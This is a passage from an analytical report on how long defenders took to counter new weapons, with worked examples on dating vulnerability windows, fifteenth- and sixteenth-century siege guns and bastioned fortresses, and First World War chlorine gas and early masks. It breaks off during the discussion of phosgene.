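# How long defenders took to answer new weapons, from siege guns to missiles and drones

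## What a vulnerability window is and how to date one

A vulnerability window is the time between a new weapon's first effective use and the point at which a fielded defense has cut its effect to a stated level. The siege guns that broke town walls in the fifteenth century opened one, as did poison gas, the submarine, the long-range missile and the small drone later. While the window is open, defenders have little that works, and they lose more people, ships or ground than they did before. The weapon may stay in use for generations after the window closes.

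Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, calls it a truism that defensive technology generally lags offensive technology. The truism gives no length for the lag, and planners need one, especially if AI speeds up the design of both weapons and defenses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, warns that work on AI for defense may also speed up offensive capabilities. Whether defenders would then have more or less time depends on how long they took in the past, and the measured length of a past window depends a good deal on where one starts and stops counting.

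### The five stages of the lag

In this definition, effective use means use that does measurable harm, so a failed trial on a battlefield does not count. A defense is fielded once the units that need it have it; a drawing or test article is not enough. The stated level is a figure the analyst names, usually a loss rate, which is the share of ships, aircraft, missiles or other units lost per voyage, sortie or attack. A defense, also called a countermeasure or counter, is anything that reduces the weapon's effect, including a device such as a mask, a structure such as a rampart, a change of tactics, or a new organization.

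Getting such a counter into service takes five stages: recognizing the threat, devising a counter, producing it, fielding it with trained people, and using it. Suppose an enemy lays a new sea mine that existing sweeping gear cannot clear. Ships go down in a channel that the navy swept the day before, and somebody has to work out that a new kind of mine, not a submarine, sank them. Engineers then have to get hold of a mine, take it apart, and build gear that sets it off at a safe distance. Factories have to make several hundred sets, which have to reach the ports, where crews learn to tow them. Last, admirals have to send the sweepers out every morning and hold the merchant ships back until the channel is clear. The navy still loses ships if it has finished only four of the five stages. Time lost at the last stage, when a workable counter is known but nobody uses it, is the adoption lag.

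Call the total time from the start of the defender's work to a counter in use the lag, *L*. Defenders sometimes begin before the first attack, because spies, scientists or a neighbor's war have warned them. Call that head start *h*. The window *W* is then

*W* = *L* − *h* if *h* is smaller than *L*, and *W* = 0 otherwise.

A defender who needs five years to answer a weapon and begins three years before the first attack has a vulnerability window of two years. One who begins six years before has no window, and such cases are easy to overlook because histories rarely give much space to weapons that fail on their first day. If each stage begins only when the previous one ends, the lag *L* is the sum of the stages; a ministry can shorten it by ordering production before the trials are over. Speeding up a single stage can save no more than the length of that stage, so halving a two-month design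 stage cuts a thirty-month lag by only one month.

Software engineers divide the vulnerability window in much the same way. For instance, *Cyber Autonomy* (2020), a paper on automated defense, separates the time to disclose a flaw, the time to write a patch and the time to install it.

### What the window is not

Most academic writing about attack and defense concerns the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the attacker or, more loosely, whether attacking or defending is easier. The balance is a level that can be assessed on any given day, while a vulnerability window is a length of time. A small country on an open plain beside a large neighbor may face a bad balance for three hundred years for reasons unrelated to any new weapon. A new weapon may also triple a fleet's losses for half a year in a war that still favors the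 defender overall.

A weapon's spread to other states follows a separate timeline, because it measures how many states own the weapon rather than how many can stop it. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of how general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces, finds that these technologies spread slowly because users first need complementary inventions, new organizations and newly skilled people. A state can copy a rival's weapon within a year and still have no defense against it, so both sides have open windows. An inventor can also keep a monopoly on a weapon that everyone else has learned to defeat.

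Assimilation is the process by which the owner of a new weapon learns the tactics and organization that make it effective. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a report for the US Army, puts 15 to 20 years between a weapon's invention and its adoption. It treats assimilation as a further step, which is complete when troops use the weapon with confidence and their own casualties fall. Trevor Dupuy, the soldier and historian who directed the research organization, thought this last step mattered more than invention or adoption, in a passage that the Dupuy Institute reproduces. The 15 to 20 years measures how long armies take to adopt their own weapons, not how long defenders take to respond. Slow assimilation gives defenders time to work on an answer while the weapon is still doing little harm.

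The phrase has a second meaning in international relations. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) describes "windows of vulnerability" that open when a state is losing ground to a rival and expects to be weaker later. Such a state has a motive to attack before it weakens further, and Van Evera argues that this motive is stronger when conquest is easy. His windows concern the total resources of two states, and he sees them as dangerous because they start wars. In this report, a window concerns one weapon and one defense, generally in a war that has already begun.

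### Where to start counting

Historians can date the start of a vulnerability window from at least three events: the weapon's first working prototype, its first use in combat, or its first mass use. Suppose a workshop fires a prototype rocket in 1900, an army tries twenty of the rockets in a border war in 1906, and the same army fires them by the thousand in 1908. The defender issues an effective counter to all its units in 1909. The defender's response took nine years, three years or one year, and each figure is factually correct, because each counts from a different event.

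The choice of start date should depend on the question being asked. The prototype date shows how much warning a well-informed defender could have had, unless the prototype was secret. First combat use shows when the defender had evidence to work with, perhaps an unexploded round or a crater to measure. Mass use shows when the harm became large. Under the definition given at the start, the window opens at first *effective* use, which means 1906 if the twenty rockets did measurable harm and 1908 if they did not. A historian therefore has to check the casualty returns of the border war before choosing a date.

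Some technologies have no clear first use from which to date a window. *Engines of Power* observes that one could trace today's precision weapons back to nineteenth-century electrical inventions. To avoid that absurdity, it dates a military transformation from when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. That is sensible for electricity, but "wide" is vague enough that dates could differ by a decade.

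The length of a vulnerability window can depend heavily on its start date, as an example from air defense shows. Norsk Luftvern's *The Offence Sets the Agenda* (2026), an article on a specialist blog, describes a gap of roughly five to eight years between the maturing of a threat and the defensive answer to it. It dates the threat, the nuclear-armed strategic bomber, to around 1949. The answers are the American Nike Ajax missile, operational in 1953, and the Soviet SA-2, operational in 1957, which gives gaps of four and eight years. But the two missiles defended different countries against different bombers. The year 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, is a fair start for the United States. The Soviet Union had faced a nuclear-armed opponent since 1945, and counted from then, the SA-2 took twelve years. Both gaps end when the missile entered service, and there is no loss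 rate to show how well either system worked, because no nuclear raid ever tested them. The article measures a peacetime procurement lag, which is useful but not directly comparable to a wartime window.

### Where to stop counting

Historians can also choose how to date the end of a window. They can use the first counter, meaning the first device or tactic that worked anywhere, general issue, when most of the units at risk have it, or the point when the loss rate returns to its earlier level. The first counter is the easiest to find in the archives, because inventors and ministries like to record it, and it makes the defender's response look fastest.

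The same choice arises in computer security. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (2014) tracked the response to newly defined classes of threat through publications, articles and patents. It assumed that a new product appears at least a year after the first patent application, and concluded that systems may lack good protection for at least two to three years after the professional community has defined a threat. The delay would have looked shorter if the count had ended at the first academic article or patent, and longer if it had continued until most customers had installed the product. The study lists as a limitation that it did not relate this activity to the damage the threats caused.

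The length of a vulnerability window depends on which event marks its end. Suppose a merchant fleet normally loses 2% of its ships per voyage, and a new weapon raises losses to 10%. In month 3, one escort group gets a device that works. By month 6, most escorts have it, and losses fall to 5%. In month 12, with better training, losses return to 2%. The window is 3 months if it ends with the first counter, 6 months if it ends with general issue, and 12 months if it ends when losses return to normal. A writer can therefore make the same defenders look quick or slow by choosing the end point.

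None of those figures says how much harm was done. For that one needs the excess loss, which is the amount by which the loss rate stood above normal, multiplied by the time it stayed there. Write *r*(*t*) for the loss rate in month *t* and *r*₀ for the normal rate:

excess loss = sum over all months of [*r*(*t*) − *r*₀].

For the first six months, the monthly loss rate is 8 percentage points above normal, which adds up to 48 percentage-point-months. For the next six, it is 3 points above normal, which adds 18 and brings the total to 66. If the fleet makes 1,000 voyages a month, that is 660 more ships lost than usual.

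A second weapon, by comparison, raises losses from 2% to 4% and keeps them there for 30 months before the defenders bring them down again.

| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss rate | 10% | 4% |
| Months until losses are back at 2% | 12 | 30 |
| Months until losses are at or below 5% | 6 | 0 |
| Excess loss, in percentage-point-months | 66 | 60 |
| Extra ships lost, at 1,000 voyages a month | 660 | 600 |

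Weapon B has a window two and a half times as long as weapon A's but does slightly less harm. If the stated loss level is 5%, weapon B has no window, because the losses it causes never rise that high, and weapon A has the longer window. An account of a real case therefore has to give the duration and the damage separately, and state the loss level used to measure the duration.

Real loss records are less regular than this example, which treats the loss rate as flat between the stated months. If the rate instead fell in straight lines from 10% to 5% and from 5% to 2%, the excess would be 42 rather than 66, but the window would start and end at the same times. Small monthly counts also make it harder to tell when the window closes. A fleet that makes 50 voyages a month loses one ship at a 2% loss rate and two at 4%, and luck alone can change a month's count by that much. It is therefore safer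 to require that losses stay down for several months before calling the window closed.

Shipowners also react. If they keep half the fleet in port for the first six months, 500 ships a month sail at the high loss rate, and the extra sinkings over the year drop from 660 to 420. The loss rate and the window do not change, but 3,000 voyages do not take place, and the cargo they would have carried is also part of the harm the weapon caused. A low count of ships sunk can result from a good defense or from fewer ships sailing.

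Losses may also fall because the attacker has run out of weapons, moved them to another front or lost the bases they came from. The loss curve looks the same in these cases as after a successful counter, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as records of how many attacks the enemy launched and how many the defense stopped.

### Windows that stay open, close halfway or reopen

Some windows have no end date because the war ended before any counter arrived. Such a window can only be recorded as "at least" the number of months from first effective use to the armistice. Statisticians call observations of this kind censored, and medical researchers meet them whenever a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Suppose that four weapons have windows of 3, 6, 12 and at least 30 months. Leaving out the unfinished window gives an average of 7 months, and treating it as exactly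 30 months gives a little under 13. Both averages are too low, and the first is badly so because it omits the weapon that the defenders found hardest to counter. The median is a better measure here because it is 9 months, midway between 6 and 12, however long the last window would have run.

When a weapon went unanswered, a counter may have been possible but not found in time, or there may have been none to find. Sotos, writing about engineered disease, reports an argument that some defenses are impossible. It starts from Cohen's 1987 theorem about invasive self-replicating software and concludes that no treatment could stop every possible engineered organism, though Sotos leaves open whether the theorem strictly applies to biology. Even where such a proof holds, it rules out only a universal defense. Engineers or doctors might still find a defense against a particular weapon that is already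 in use and that they can examine. For a given historical weapon, the evidence usually shows only that there was no counter before the war ended, not whether one was possible.

Far more often, a counter works only in part. Suppose that losses in the invented fleet fall to 5% in month 6 and stay there. The window lasted 6 months if 5% counts as closing it, but it never closed if losses had to return to the old 2%. Historians who write that a weapon "was mastered" and others who write that it "remained deadly" may therefore be describing the same fleet. Reporting both the level at which losses settled and the month they reached it avoids this confusion.

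Attackers can reopen a closed window with a counter-countermeasure, a change of weapon or tactic that defeats a countermeasure. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) describes how one side suffers under a new technology and manages as best it can while it develops a reply. Its enemy has meanwhile been working on the next generation, so the reply is already weakened when it arrives. The paper borrows the term "adversarial invalidation" for the extent of this weakening. A counter can therefore be developed quickly and still come too late.

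A reopened window needs its own rule. Suppose the invented fleet is back at 2% in month 12, and in month 15 the attacker changes tactics and drives losses to 6% for four months. The original window is still 12 months, but the total time above normal is 16 months and the span from first opening to last closing is 19. The excess loss rises from 66 to 82. In a long campaign with many reopenings, the total time above normal best describes the defender's experience, while the length of each separate window better shows how fast the defender answers. These two measures can differ widely for drones and electronic warfare.

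### Levy's objection to the balance, and how much of it touches the window

Anyone proposing a new measure of attack and defense ought to know why the offense-defense balance has been a troubled concept. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed how earlier writers had used the term. They had variously meant the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of particular weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, or the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that holds for one of these meanings need not hold for another. For example, two states whose missiles can destroy each other's missiles on the ground have a strong incentive to strike first, though neither could occupy any of the other's territory. The claim that wars are more frequent when offense is dominant is therefore ambiguous until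 its author specifies the meaning. Levy also found that writers disagreed about which past periods had favored the attacker. He concluded that the concept was too vague and broad to be useful in theory, though some of the narrower variables within it might be.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent 100 and the attacker must spend 300 to break through, the ratio is 3. If a new weapon cuts the attacker's cost to 150, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the balance shifts toward offense. They assume that both sides choose the best forces and strategies available, so a general's blunders don't affect the measure. They also argue that analysts can estimate the ratio with the methods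 military planners already use to predict the outcome of campaigns.

This definition answers the charge of ambiguity only for those who accept it, and not everyone has. In the same journal issue, Van Evera used the balance to mean the relative ease of aggression and of defense against it, and he included diplomacy among its causes. He proposed measuring it by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the underlying idea on railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Recent writing on computer attacks is divided in the same way. *Uplifted Attackers, Human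 Defenders* (2025) defines the balance by the investment each side needs for victory and credits Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formalization, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it only as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists meanings that range from spending to damage to inconvenience, and doubts that asking which side the balance favors is of much use even once the term is defined, a conclusion very close to the one Levy reached forty-one years earlier.

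Part of the criticism does not apply to vulnerability windows. Dating a window requires establishing only what one side's weapon did to the other side and for how long, without deciding whether a tank or a railroad is inherently offensive. It also does not depend on a theory of why wars start, which was what Lieber criticized.

The charge of ambiguity does apply to vulnerability windows. As the invented fleet shows, "the defense caught up" can mean that the first counter appeared, that the counter reached general issue, or that losses returned to their earlier rate. Two historians can therefore disagree about a window's length by a factor of four without noticing. But there are only a few possible end points, and each is a date, so a writer can remove most of the ambiguity by stating which one they use. Someone who has to combine geography, alliances and technology into a single balance has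 no such simple fix.

A harder problem is that tactical results can differ from the outcome of a war. A loss rate measures ships lost per voyage or aircraft lost per sortie, while the offense-defense balance, for Van Evera as for Glaser and Kaufmann, concerns taking territory. A fleet's loss rate can return to its old 2% even though the port it sails to has fallen, and a country can win a war before its window closes. So the window doesn't show who was winning, and a long one is not by itself evidence that offense had the advantage.

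The window also doesn't account for cost. A defense that brings losses back to normal closes the window even if it costs ten times what the attacker spends, though the defender may be unable to sustain that expense. A separate measure, the cost-exchange ratio, divides what the defender spends to stop one more attacking unit by what that unit cost the attacker.

The vulnerability window includes the adoption lag, when the defender is not doing the best it could. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio leaves this out by design, because they assume that states make the best use of what they have. On that assumption, a navy that knows how to protect its merchant ships but declines to do so for two years would face the same balance as a navy that acted at once, because an optimal defense costs the same for both, even though its losses would be far higher.

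## Counters that must be built: siege guns and bastioned fortresses

The counter to the siege gun was a new kind of town wall, which every town had to build on its own ground, often after pulling down houses and churches to make room. The lag therefore combines two very different periods, the time engineers took to design a wall that could withstand cannon and the time a country took to pay for and build enough such walls to change the course of a war.

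### How guns beat the medieval wall

Medieval builders made town walls tall and fairly thin, because the walls had to keep out men with ladders. Their height made them easy targets for heavy guns, whose balls cracked the blocks and loosened the mortar. Gunners who kept hitting the same low stretch could destroy the support for the wall above it, until the upper part fell under its own weight. The rubble fell into the ditch and formed a ramp for the attackers.

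Guns took about a century to become good enough to overcome town walls. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers 1993) traces their progress from siege to siege. English guns at Berwick in 1333 fired into the town and smashed houses, but the besiegers still had to starve the defenders out. Rouen held out against many bombards (early heavy guns) for nearly six months in 1418 and 1419, until its food ran out. From about 1423, French chroniclers began to mention garrisons that surrendered because guns had made their walls indefensible. Harfleur resisted the English for over three months in 1440 but the French for only 17 days in 1449. At Blaye in 1451, the town walls were down in many places after five days.

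Rogers traces the change to improvements made between 1400 and 1430. Gunmakers lengthened the barrels of large guns from little more than the width of the ball to at least three times that width, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer. A ball that leaves the muzzle 40% faster hits with about twice the energy. Longer barrels also worked with a looser fit, so crews no longer had to seal each ball in place with wet mud and straw and wait for it to dry. That procedure was so slow that one master gunner who fired three times in a day was suspected of being in league with the devil and had to make a pilgrimage from Metz to Rome. Powder makers meanwhile began to mix their powder wet and dry it into grains, which burned faster. Gunners' estimates of its strength ranged from 1.5 to 3 times that of the earlier powder.

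The big guns of these decades fired stone balls. Iron balls came into general use only between the 1450s and the 1470s, along with the two-wheeled carriage. That was too late to give attackers their first advantage over walls, but iron shot helped them bring wall-breaking guns to many more places. Iron is nearly three times as dense as stone, so a smaller gun could hit as hard and still keep up with an army.

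The difference between the two sieges of Harfleur reflects resources as well as gun design, since Rogers calls the English siege train weak, while the French king brought sixteen large bombards in 1449. A contemporary English list names a hundred strongpoints that the French took in 1450, but most of them surrendered without a siege. Their garrisons may have feared the guns, or may have seen that England was losing. Guienne, in the southwest, is better evidence that the guns mattered, because its people favored the English and it still fell quickly in 1451.

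### Earth, ditch and bastion

To survive bombardment, a wall had to be a smaller target and made of something that would not crack. Rabà (2022), in *Technological Innovation and Search for Consensus*, describes the cheapest version, which engineers applied to old town walls during the Habsburg-Valois wars in Italy. They cut down the towers and walls, banked sloping earth against what remained, and dug a ditch around it. Soil absorbs a cannonball by shifting, while a stone block would split. The ditch made up for some of the lost height because attackers had to fight uphill. Workers then faced the banks with brick or stone and built platforms on them for heavy guns.

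Those platforms had to be broad to hold heavy guns, and a broad platform that juts out from a wall shelters anyone standing directly in front of it. The men on top cannot lean out over the thick parapet, and gunners elsewhere on the wall cannot see around the corner. Soldiers call this sheltered area dead ground. Suppose a square-fronted gun tower is 60 meters wide and projects 30 meters from the wall, and the nearest guns that can cover it are on the line of the wall, 200 meters to either side of the tower. Shots that just clear the front corners miss a triangle in front of the tower 60 meters wide and 4.5 meters deep, enough room for a party of miners with picks and gunpowder.

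The angled bastion extends the fortress to fill that triangle. Its front comes to a point, and its two faces run along the neighboring guns' lines of fire, so a ball fired from the next bastion travels the whole length of the face and hits anyone sheltering against it. Each bastion depends on its neighbors for this protection, so a town that had finished only half its circuit still had dead ground.

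### When the window opened

Counted from the first effective use of siege guns, the defenders' response time starts in France in the 1420s. For Italy the usual starting date is 1494, when Charles VIII of France invaded to claim the kingdom of Naples. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini, writing decades later, thought the French guns did in hours what had taken days in Italy. He described them as bronze, lighter than earlier guns, and drawn by horses at the pace of the marching army. The University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494*, a short commentary that quotes this description, takes the strong view that the new guns were the secret of Charles's success, and reports that eight of northern Italy's chief strongholds were destroyed in little over a year.

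Clough (1995), in *The Romagna campaign of 1494*, gives reasons to doubt that guns decided so much. A Neapolitan army tried to block the French and their Milanese allies in the Romagna, in northeastern Italy. Its commander, the duke of Calabria, did not dare advance on Milan with fewer than 10,000 men, and never had that many. The rulers of Bologna, Imola and Forlì avoided committing to either side. In October the French and Milanese attacked the small fortress of Mordano, breached its wall after a three-hour bombardment and killed most of the people inside. The duke's army, seven miles away, did not move, though the defenders had asked for help. Five days later Caterina Sforza, who ruled Imola and Forlì for her sons, came to terms.

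Mordano supports Guicciardini on the speed of the guns. His account is weaker evidence that the guns won the campaign, since the massacre and the idle relief army could explain the surrender equally well. Clough attributes the outcome to Neapolitan delay, Italian disunity and French ruthlessness. Rabà agrees that politics explains most of the collapses in the first Italian wars, but adds that cannon let invaders take the outdated minor forts in the countryside and then cut off the great cities from food and relief.

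Italian rulers also had a long warning. The French had shown what their siege train could do more than forty years earlier, and Charles had been threatening to invade for some time. Naples agreed a contract for a new defensive system in January 1494 and levied a tax of 60,000 ducats to pay for it. Work began in October, a month after Charles arrived in Italy.

### When it closed

Earth ramparts failed the first time defenders used them against the French. In September 1494, Neapolitan infantry landed at Rapallo, near Genoa, and dug in behind earth ramparts. The French flagship bombarded them from the sea, and troops attacked them from front and rear. The ramparts could stop cannonballs but did not protect the men from behind, and the Neapolitans suffered heavy casualties.

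Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates the first fortresses able to withstand the new guns to the 1520s, while Rogers dates them to the 1520s through the 1540s. Both ranges mark when the design first worked, not when any country completed its defenses. A stricter end point is the first time such works defeated a major invasion, and a good candidate is Emperor Charles V's failed attack on Provence in 1536. The French built a fortified camp near Avignon in two weeks, with ditches, earthworks and gun platforms, and banked earth against the walls of Arles in thirteen days. Guicciardini had written that in the age of the new cannon, "whenever the open country was lost, the state was lost with it". The French commander in Provence, Anne de Montmorency, now argued that with so many strongholds "a single battle cannot conquer the country of the enemy".

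The possible lengths of the window, in years, differ by a factor of more than four:

| Count starts | Count ends in 1520, when the new fortresses begin to affect campaigns | Count ends in 1536, when the invasion of Provence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1423, guns force French garrisons to surrender | 97 | 113 |
| 1449, Harfleur falls in 17 days | 71 | 87 |
| 1494, Charles VIII enters Italy | 26 | 42 |

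The first row is the right one for Europe as a whole, because siege guns were already doing measurable harm in the 1420s. The last row fits an Italian prince who had not faced French-style guns before 1494.

The fortresses of the 1530s let defenders hold out for longer again, but they could still be captured. Carignano, a town on the river Po, resisted a French siege for months in 1544 and then fell. According to Rabà, the builders expected no fortress to hold indefinitely. They wanted it to hold until a relief army came, or until the besiegers had eaten everything within reach and begun to disband. Walls had given defenders roughly as much time before the guns improved, when Meaux and Cherbourg each lasted seven months.

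### Weeks in earth, years in stone

Defenders spent most of the century working out the design. Rogers notes that fortifications meant to resist artillery began to appear at about the time the guns reached their height, and developed slowly for a hundred years. The materials were available throughout. Around 1450, French besiegers at Dax filled wickerwork with earth to protect themselves from the town's guns, so soldiers knew that earth stopped shot long before most towns had earth behind their walls. In the second half of the fifteenth century, the architect Francesco di Giorgio Martini still thought that anyone who could balance defense against attack would be more god than man.

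The delay may have been partly due to which defenders were losing. Rogers argues that guns favored large states, since a king with a siege train could subdue regions that had defied him, tax them, and buy more guns. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on arrows, lances and other traditional equipment. The small lords and semi-independent towns that most needed a new kind of wall were losing the revenue to build one, while the kings who could have afforded it were mostly attacking. That changed once the Habsburgs and the Valois were fighting each other over the same Italian towns, because both then had towns to defend as well as to capture.

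Once engineers knew what to do, they could fortify a town in weeks. Imperial troops seized Carignano in November 1543 and had it ready for a long siege in less than five weeks. Large stone bastions usually came later and could take years. Rabà quotes the historian David Eltis on Ghent, where earth and timber defenses around an enormous circuit cost less than 300,000 florins. François de La Noue, a French soldier of the time, reckoned that building the same works by the textbook would have cost more than six million florins and taken at least twenty years. His figures are estimates, not a builder's accounts, and they imply a larger saving than the tenfold one Eltis mentions as possible. Even a tenfold saving would decide what most towns could afford, although earth and wood decayed.

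Fortifying a region took far longer than fortifying a town. Rabà describes a race to modernize walls that began in the 1520s and 1530s and turned northwestern Italy into one huge fortified system. The work was still unfinished in 1548, when a French diplomat proposed a surprise attack on Tortona, which he thought only half fortified. Getting people to pay was the slow part. When Novara rebuilt its defenses at the end of the 1540s, the work destroyed its suburbs, the most productive part of the city, and the authorities made the surrounding villages contribute money and goods. Other villages wanted walls of their own, partly to escape such payments. In Piedmont, imperial officers often gave their own unpaid soldiers the money that towns had paid for earthworks and bastions. The walls stayed weak, and the inhabitants, tired of the garrisons, became eager to open their gates to the French.

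Attackers also adapted, without needing better guns. They too could build a rampart in a few weeks, so commanders looked for a poorly guarded town, took it by surprise or with the help of a faction inside, and dug in. The enemy then had to spend a season retaking it.

### Siena and the price of a citadel

Building a fortress could also lead its builder to lose the town. Siena, a Tuscan republic controlled by Emperor Charles V, had a pro-French party, and his ministers decided to build a citadel there to discourage it. Rulers elsewhere in Italy were doing the same, and the people of Genoa had called the fortress the French built over their city in 1507 "the Bridle". In Siena the project angered everyone and united factions that normally fought each other. They revolted in 1552 with French support, and the Spanish garrison fled into the citadel and then left.

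France then put Siena under Piero Strozzi, a Florentine exile and bitter enemy of Cosimo de' Medici, the duke of Florence. Cosimo was the emperor's richest Italian ally, and he now had to spend heavily to remove Strozzi from his border. Rabà reports that the war exhausted Cosimo's finances and drew imperial soldiers and money away from Piedmont and Lombardy, where the French advanced. The war also ended the republic of Siena. An estimate like La Noue's leaves out all of these losses because it covers only construction.

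### Parker's thesis and its critics

Many historians have given these fortresses a much larger role. In 1955 Michael Roberts proposed that changes in European warfare between 1560 and 1660 amounted to a "military revolution", and in 1988 Geoffrey Parker extended the idea in a book of that name. Parker argued that bastioned fortresses helped increase the scale of war. He also argued that, together with heavy guns, drilled infantry and warships, they helped western Europeans gain control of more than a third of the world's land by 1775.

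Rogers objected that this account began too late. He described a series of separate revolutions, in infantry, then artillery, then fortresses, then army administration, each a response to the imbalance the last had created. He called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts. In 2022 Parker adopted the same framework and dated wall-breaking artillery to the 1430s, about a decade from Rogers's date. Parker still defends a single military revolution, and holds that its parts came together at the battle of Lützen in 1632.

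Parker also withdrew the name he had given the new fortress, "trace italienne". The Belgian scholar Philippe Bragard had looked for the phrase in early modern writing and found no example. Parker searched for his own source and found none. The phrase seems to have first appeared in 1972, the year he used it in an earlier book.

Most of the criticism concerns what the fortresses caused. *Early modern military technology* (DeVries, 1992) reviews the early objections, including one by DeVries and Bert Hall that Parker's chronology was doubtful and his argument too dependent on technology. John Lynn studied the French army and concluded that fortresses could not explain its growth in the seventeenth century, which he attributed to population, wealth and the ambitions of the Bourbon kings. Jeremy Black placed the decisive changes after 1660 and attributed them to the rise of absolute monarchies.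 If Lynn and Black are right, Parker's thesis is much weaker, but the dates when walls failed and when they became effective again stay the same.

A few historians deny that the walls failed in any way that mattered. Martin van Creveld wrote that the evidence does not support the view that cannon changed the balance between attackers and fortifications, and J. R. Hale thought firearms had little effect on campaigns overall. If they were right, there would be no window of vulnerability to measure. Rogers's best reply is his list of places, including Rouen, Cherbourg and Château Gaillard. Each had taken about six or seven months to capture between 1418 and the 1420s, and the French recovered all three in 1450, along with other strongpoints.

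## Counters that are simple devices: poison gas and the mask

Fortifying northwestern Italy took decades, but rough gas masks reached the trenches within days of the first big poison gas attack in 1915. Each was a simple device that a soldier could tie over his mouth. German chemists then looked for gases that would get through the mask, force men to take it off, or hurt them without passing through it.

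### Chlorine at Ypres

Armies had tried gas earlier in the war, but it had too little effect to open a vulnerability window. Germany added an irritant to shrapnel shells in October 1914, but the British and Indian troops under fire did not notice it (Jones 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*). German tear-gas shells failed against the Russians in January 1915 because the liquid did not vaporize in the cold.

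Late in the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, opened about 6,000 cylinders, and a light wind carried some 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. Chlorine is two and a half times as heavy as air, so it flowed into trenches and shell holes. In the airways it turns to hydrochloric acid, according to the medical literature review *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. The membranes release fluid to flush it away, but the fluid keeps oxygen from reaching the blood, and the victim begins to drown. Most of the French and North African soldiers ran. The Germans gained two and a half miles by nightfall but had too few troops at hand to go farther.

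Wartime accounts greatly overstated the deaths. Auld (1918), in *Gas and flame in modern warfare*, a British chemist's memoir of his service as a gas officer, wrote that most of the men in the front line died, and Allied propaganda claimed 5,000 dead. Jones estimates between 800 and 1,400. Joy, in *Historical Aspects of Medical Defense Against Chemical Warfare*, a US Army medical history, puts the losses at perhaps 800 dead and 2,500 to 3,000 disabled among 15,000 troops. The lower figures fit the German reports, which mention few bodies on the captured ground.

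The Allies could have begun preparing earlier, because at least two German deserters had described the planned gas attack to the French and shown them crude masks. But Allied commanders assumed that this gas would do as little as the earlier ones had.

### Why the first counter took days

During the first attack, Canadians beside the French tied handkerchiefs and mufflers over their mouths and kept firing. A damp cloth could keep out some of the gas at the edge of a cloud, but not in the thick of it. The Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* reports that the Germans released chlorine again on 24 April, 2 May and 5 May, and that only the last attack succeeded. It credits Canadian units in particular with making their own cotton masks. Jones counts nine further chlorine attacks in the month-long battle. British soldiers breathing through pads soaked in neutralizing solutions,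 including urine, limited German gains to a few short lengths of trench.

The pads worked because, as Auld points out, chlorine combines easily with other substances. This also made protective chemicals easy to find. A medical note, *Prophylaxis against Asphyxiating Gases* (1916), describes a wad of cotton in gauze, soaked in 1,000 parts of hypo, 200 of sodium carbonate (washing soda), 150 of glycerin and 800 of water. Hypo, the salt photographers used to fix prints, turns chlorine into harmless chloride. The soda neutralizes the acid this releases, and the glycerin keeps the pad damp. Chemists already knew the reactions, and the ingredients were on sale. When Lord Kitchener, the war minister, asked the women of England to make pads, millions reached the War Office within a few days.

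Training took longer. Auld reports that on 24 May one regiment that had drilled seriously stood in the thickest part of a chlorine cloud and was almost unhurt, while the battalions on either side suffered serious losses. He writes that elsewhere men took off their pads during the attack to wet them again, did not wring them out, and could not breathe through the soaked cotton. Others dipped their pads in plain water, which washed out the chemicals. A few men reached a dressing station with their pads still strapped across their chests.

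Soldiers also had very little time to put their pads on. Auld's company could tie on its pads in forty seconds, but a gas cloud moving at eight miles an hour crosses fifty yards of open ground in twelve and a half seconds. Men with one type of pad therefore stuffed a loose wad into their mouths before tying the pad on.

Because the wind was unfavorable, the Germans sent no gas clouds against the British between early June and December 1915. The lack of gas casualties that summer therefore does not show that the new masks worked. The pause did give the army time to appoint chemists as instructors, each with at least 100,000 men to teach.

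### Phosgene, the hood and the box respirator

During the lull the British replaced the pad with a hood, a flannel bag with a window, soaked in the same solution. A man pulled it over his head and tucked it into his jacket. He breathed through the whole surface of the cloth, so it could be thinner than a pad, and it didn't leak around the mouth. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) dates the hood to July 1915. The hood could withstand considerable concentrations of chlorine, but its window fogged and cracked, and untrained men found it so stuffy that they thought they were suffocating.

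The next gas was phosgene. Jones calls it about a hundred times more toxic than chlorine, but the lethal concentrations in Fitzgerald's table give a ratio of about eleven for a ten-minute exposure. Its victims often seem stable at first and collapse later. British chemists had begun preparing for it early. Jones, in *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas*, writes that by July 1915 the army's Anti-Gas Department was looking for one mask that could stop many possible gases, at one point more than 70, and considered phosgene and hydrogen cyanide the most likely.

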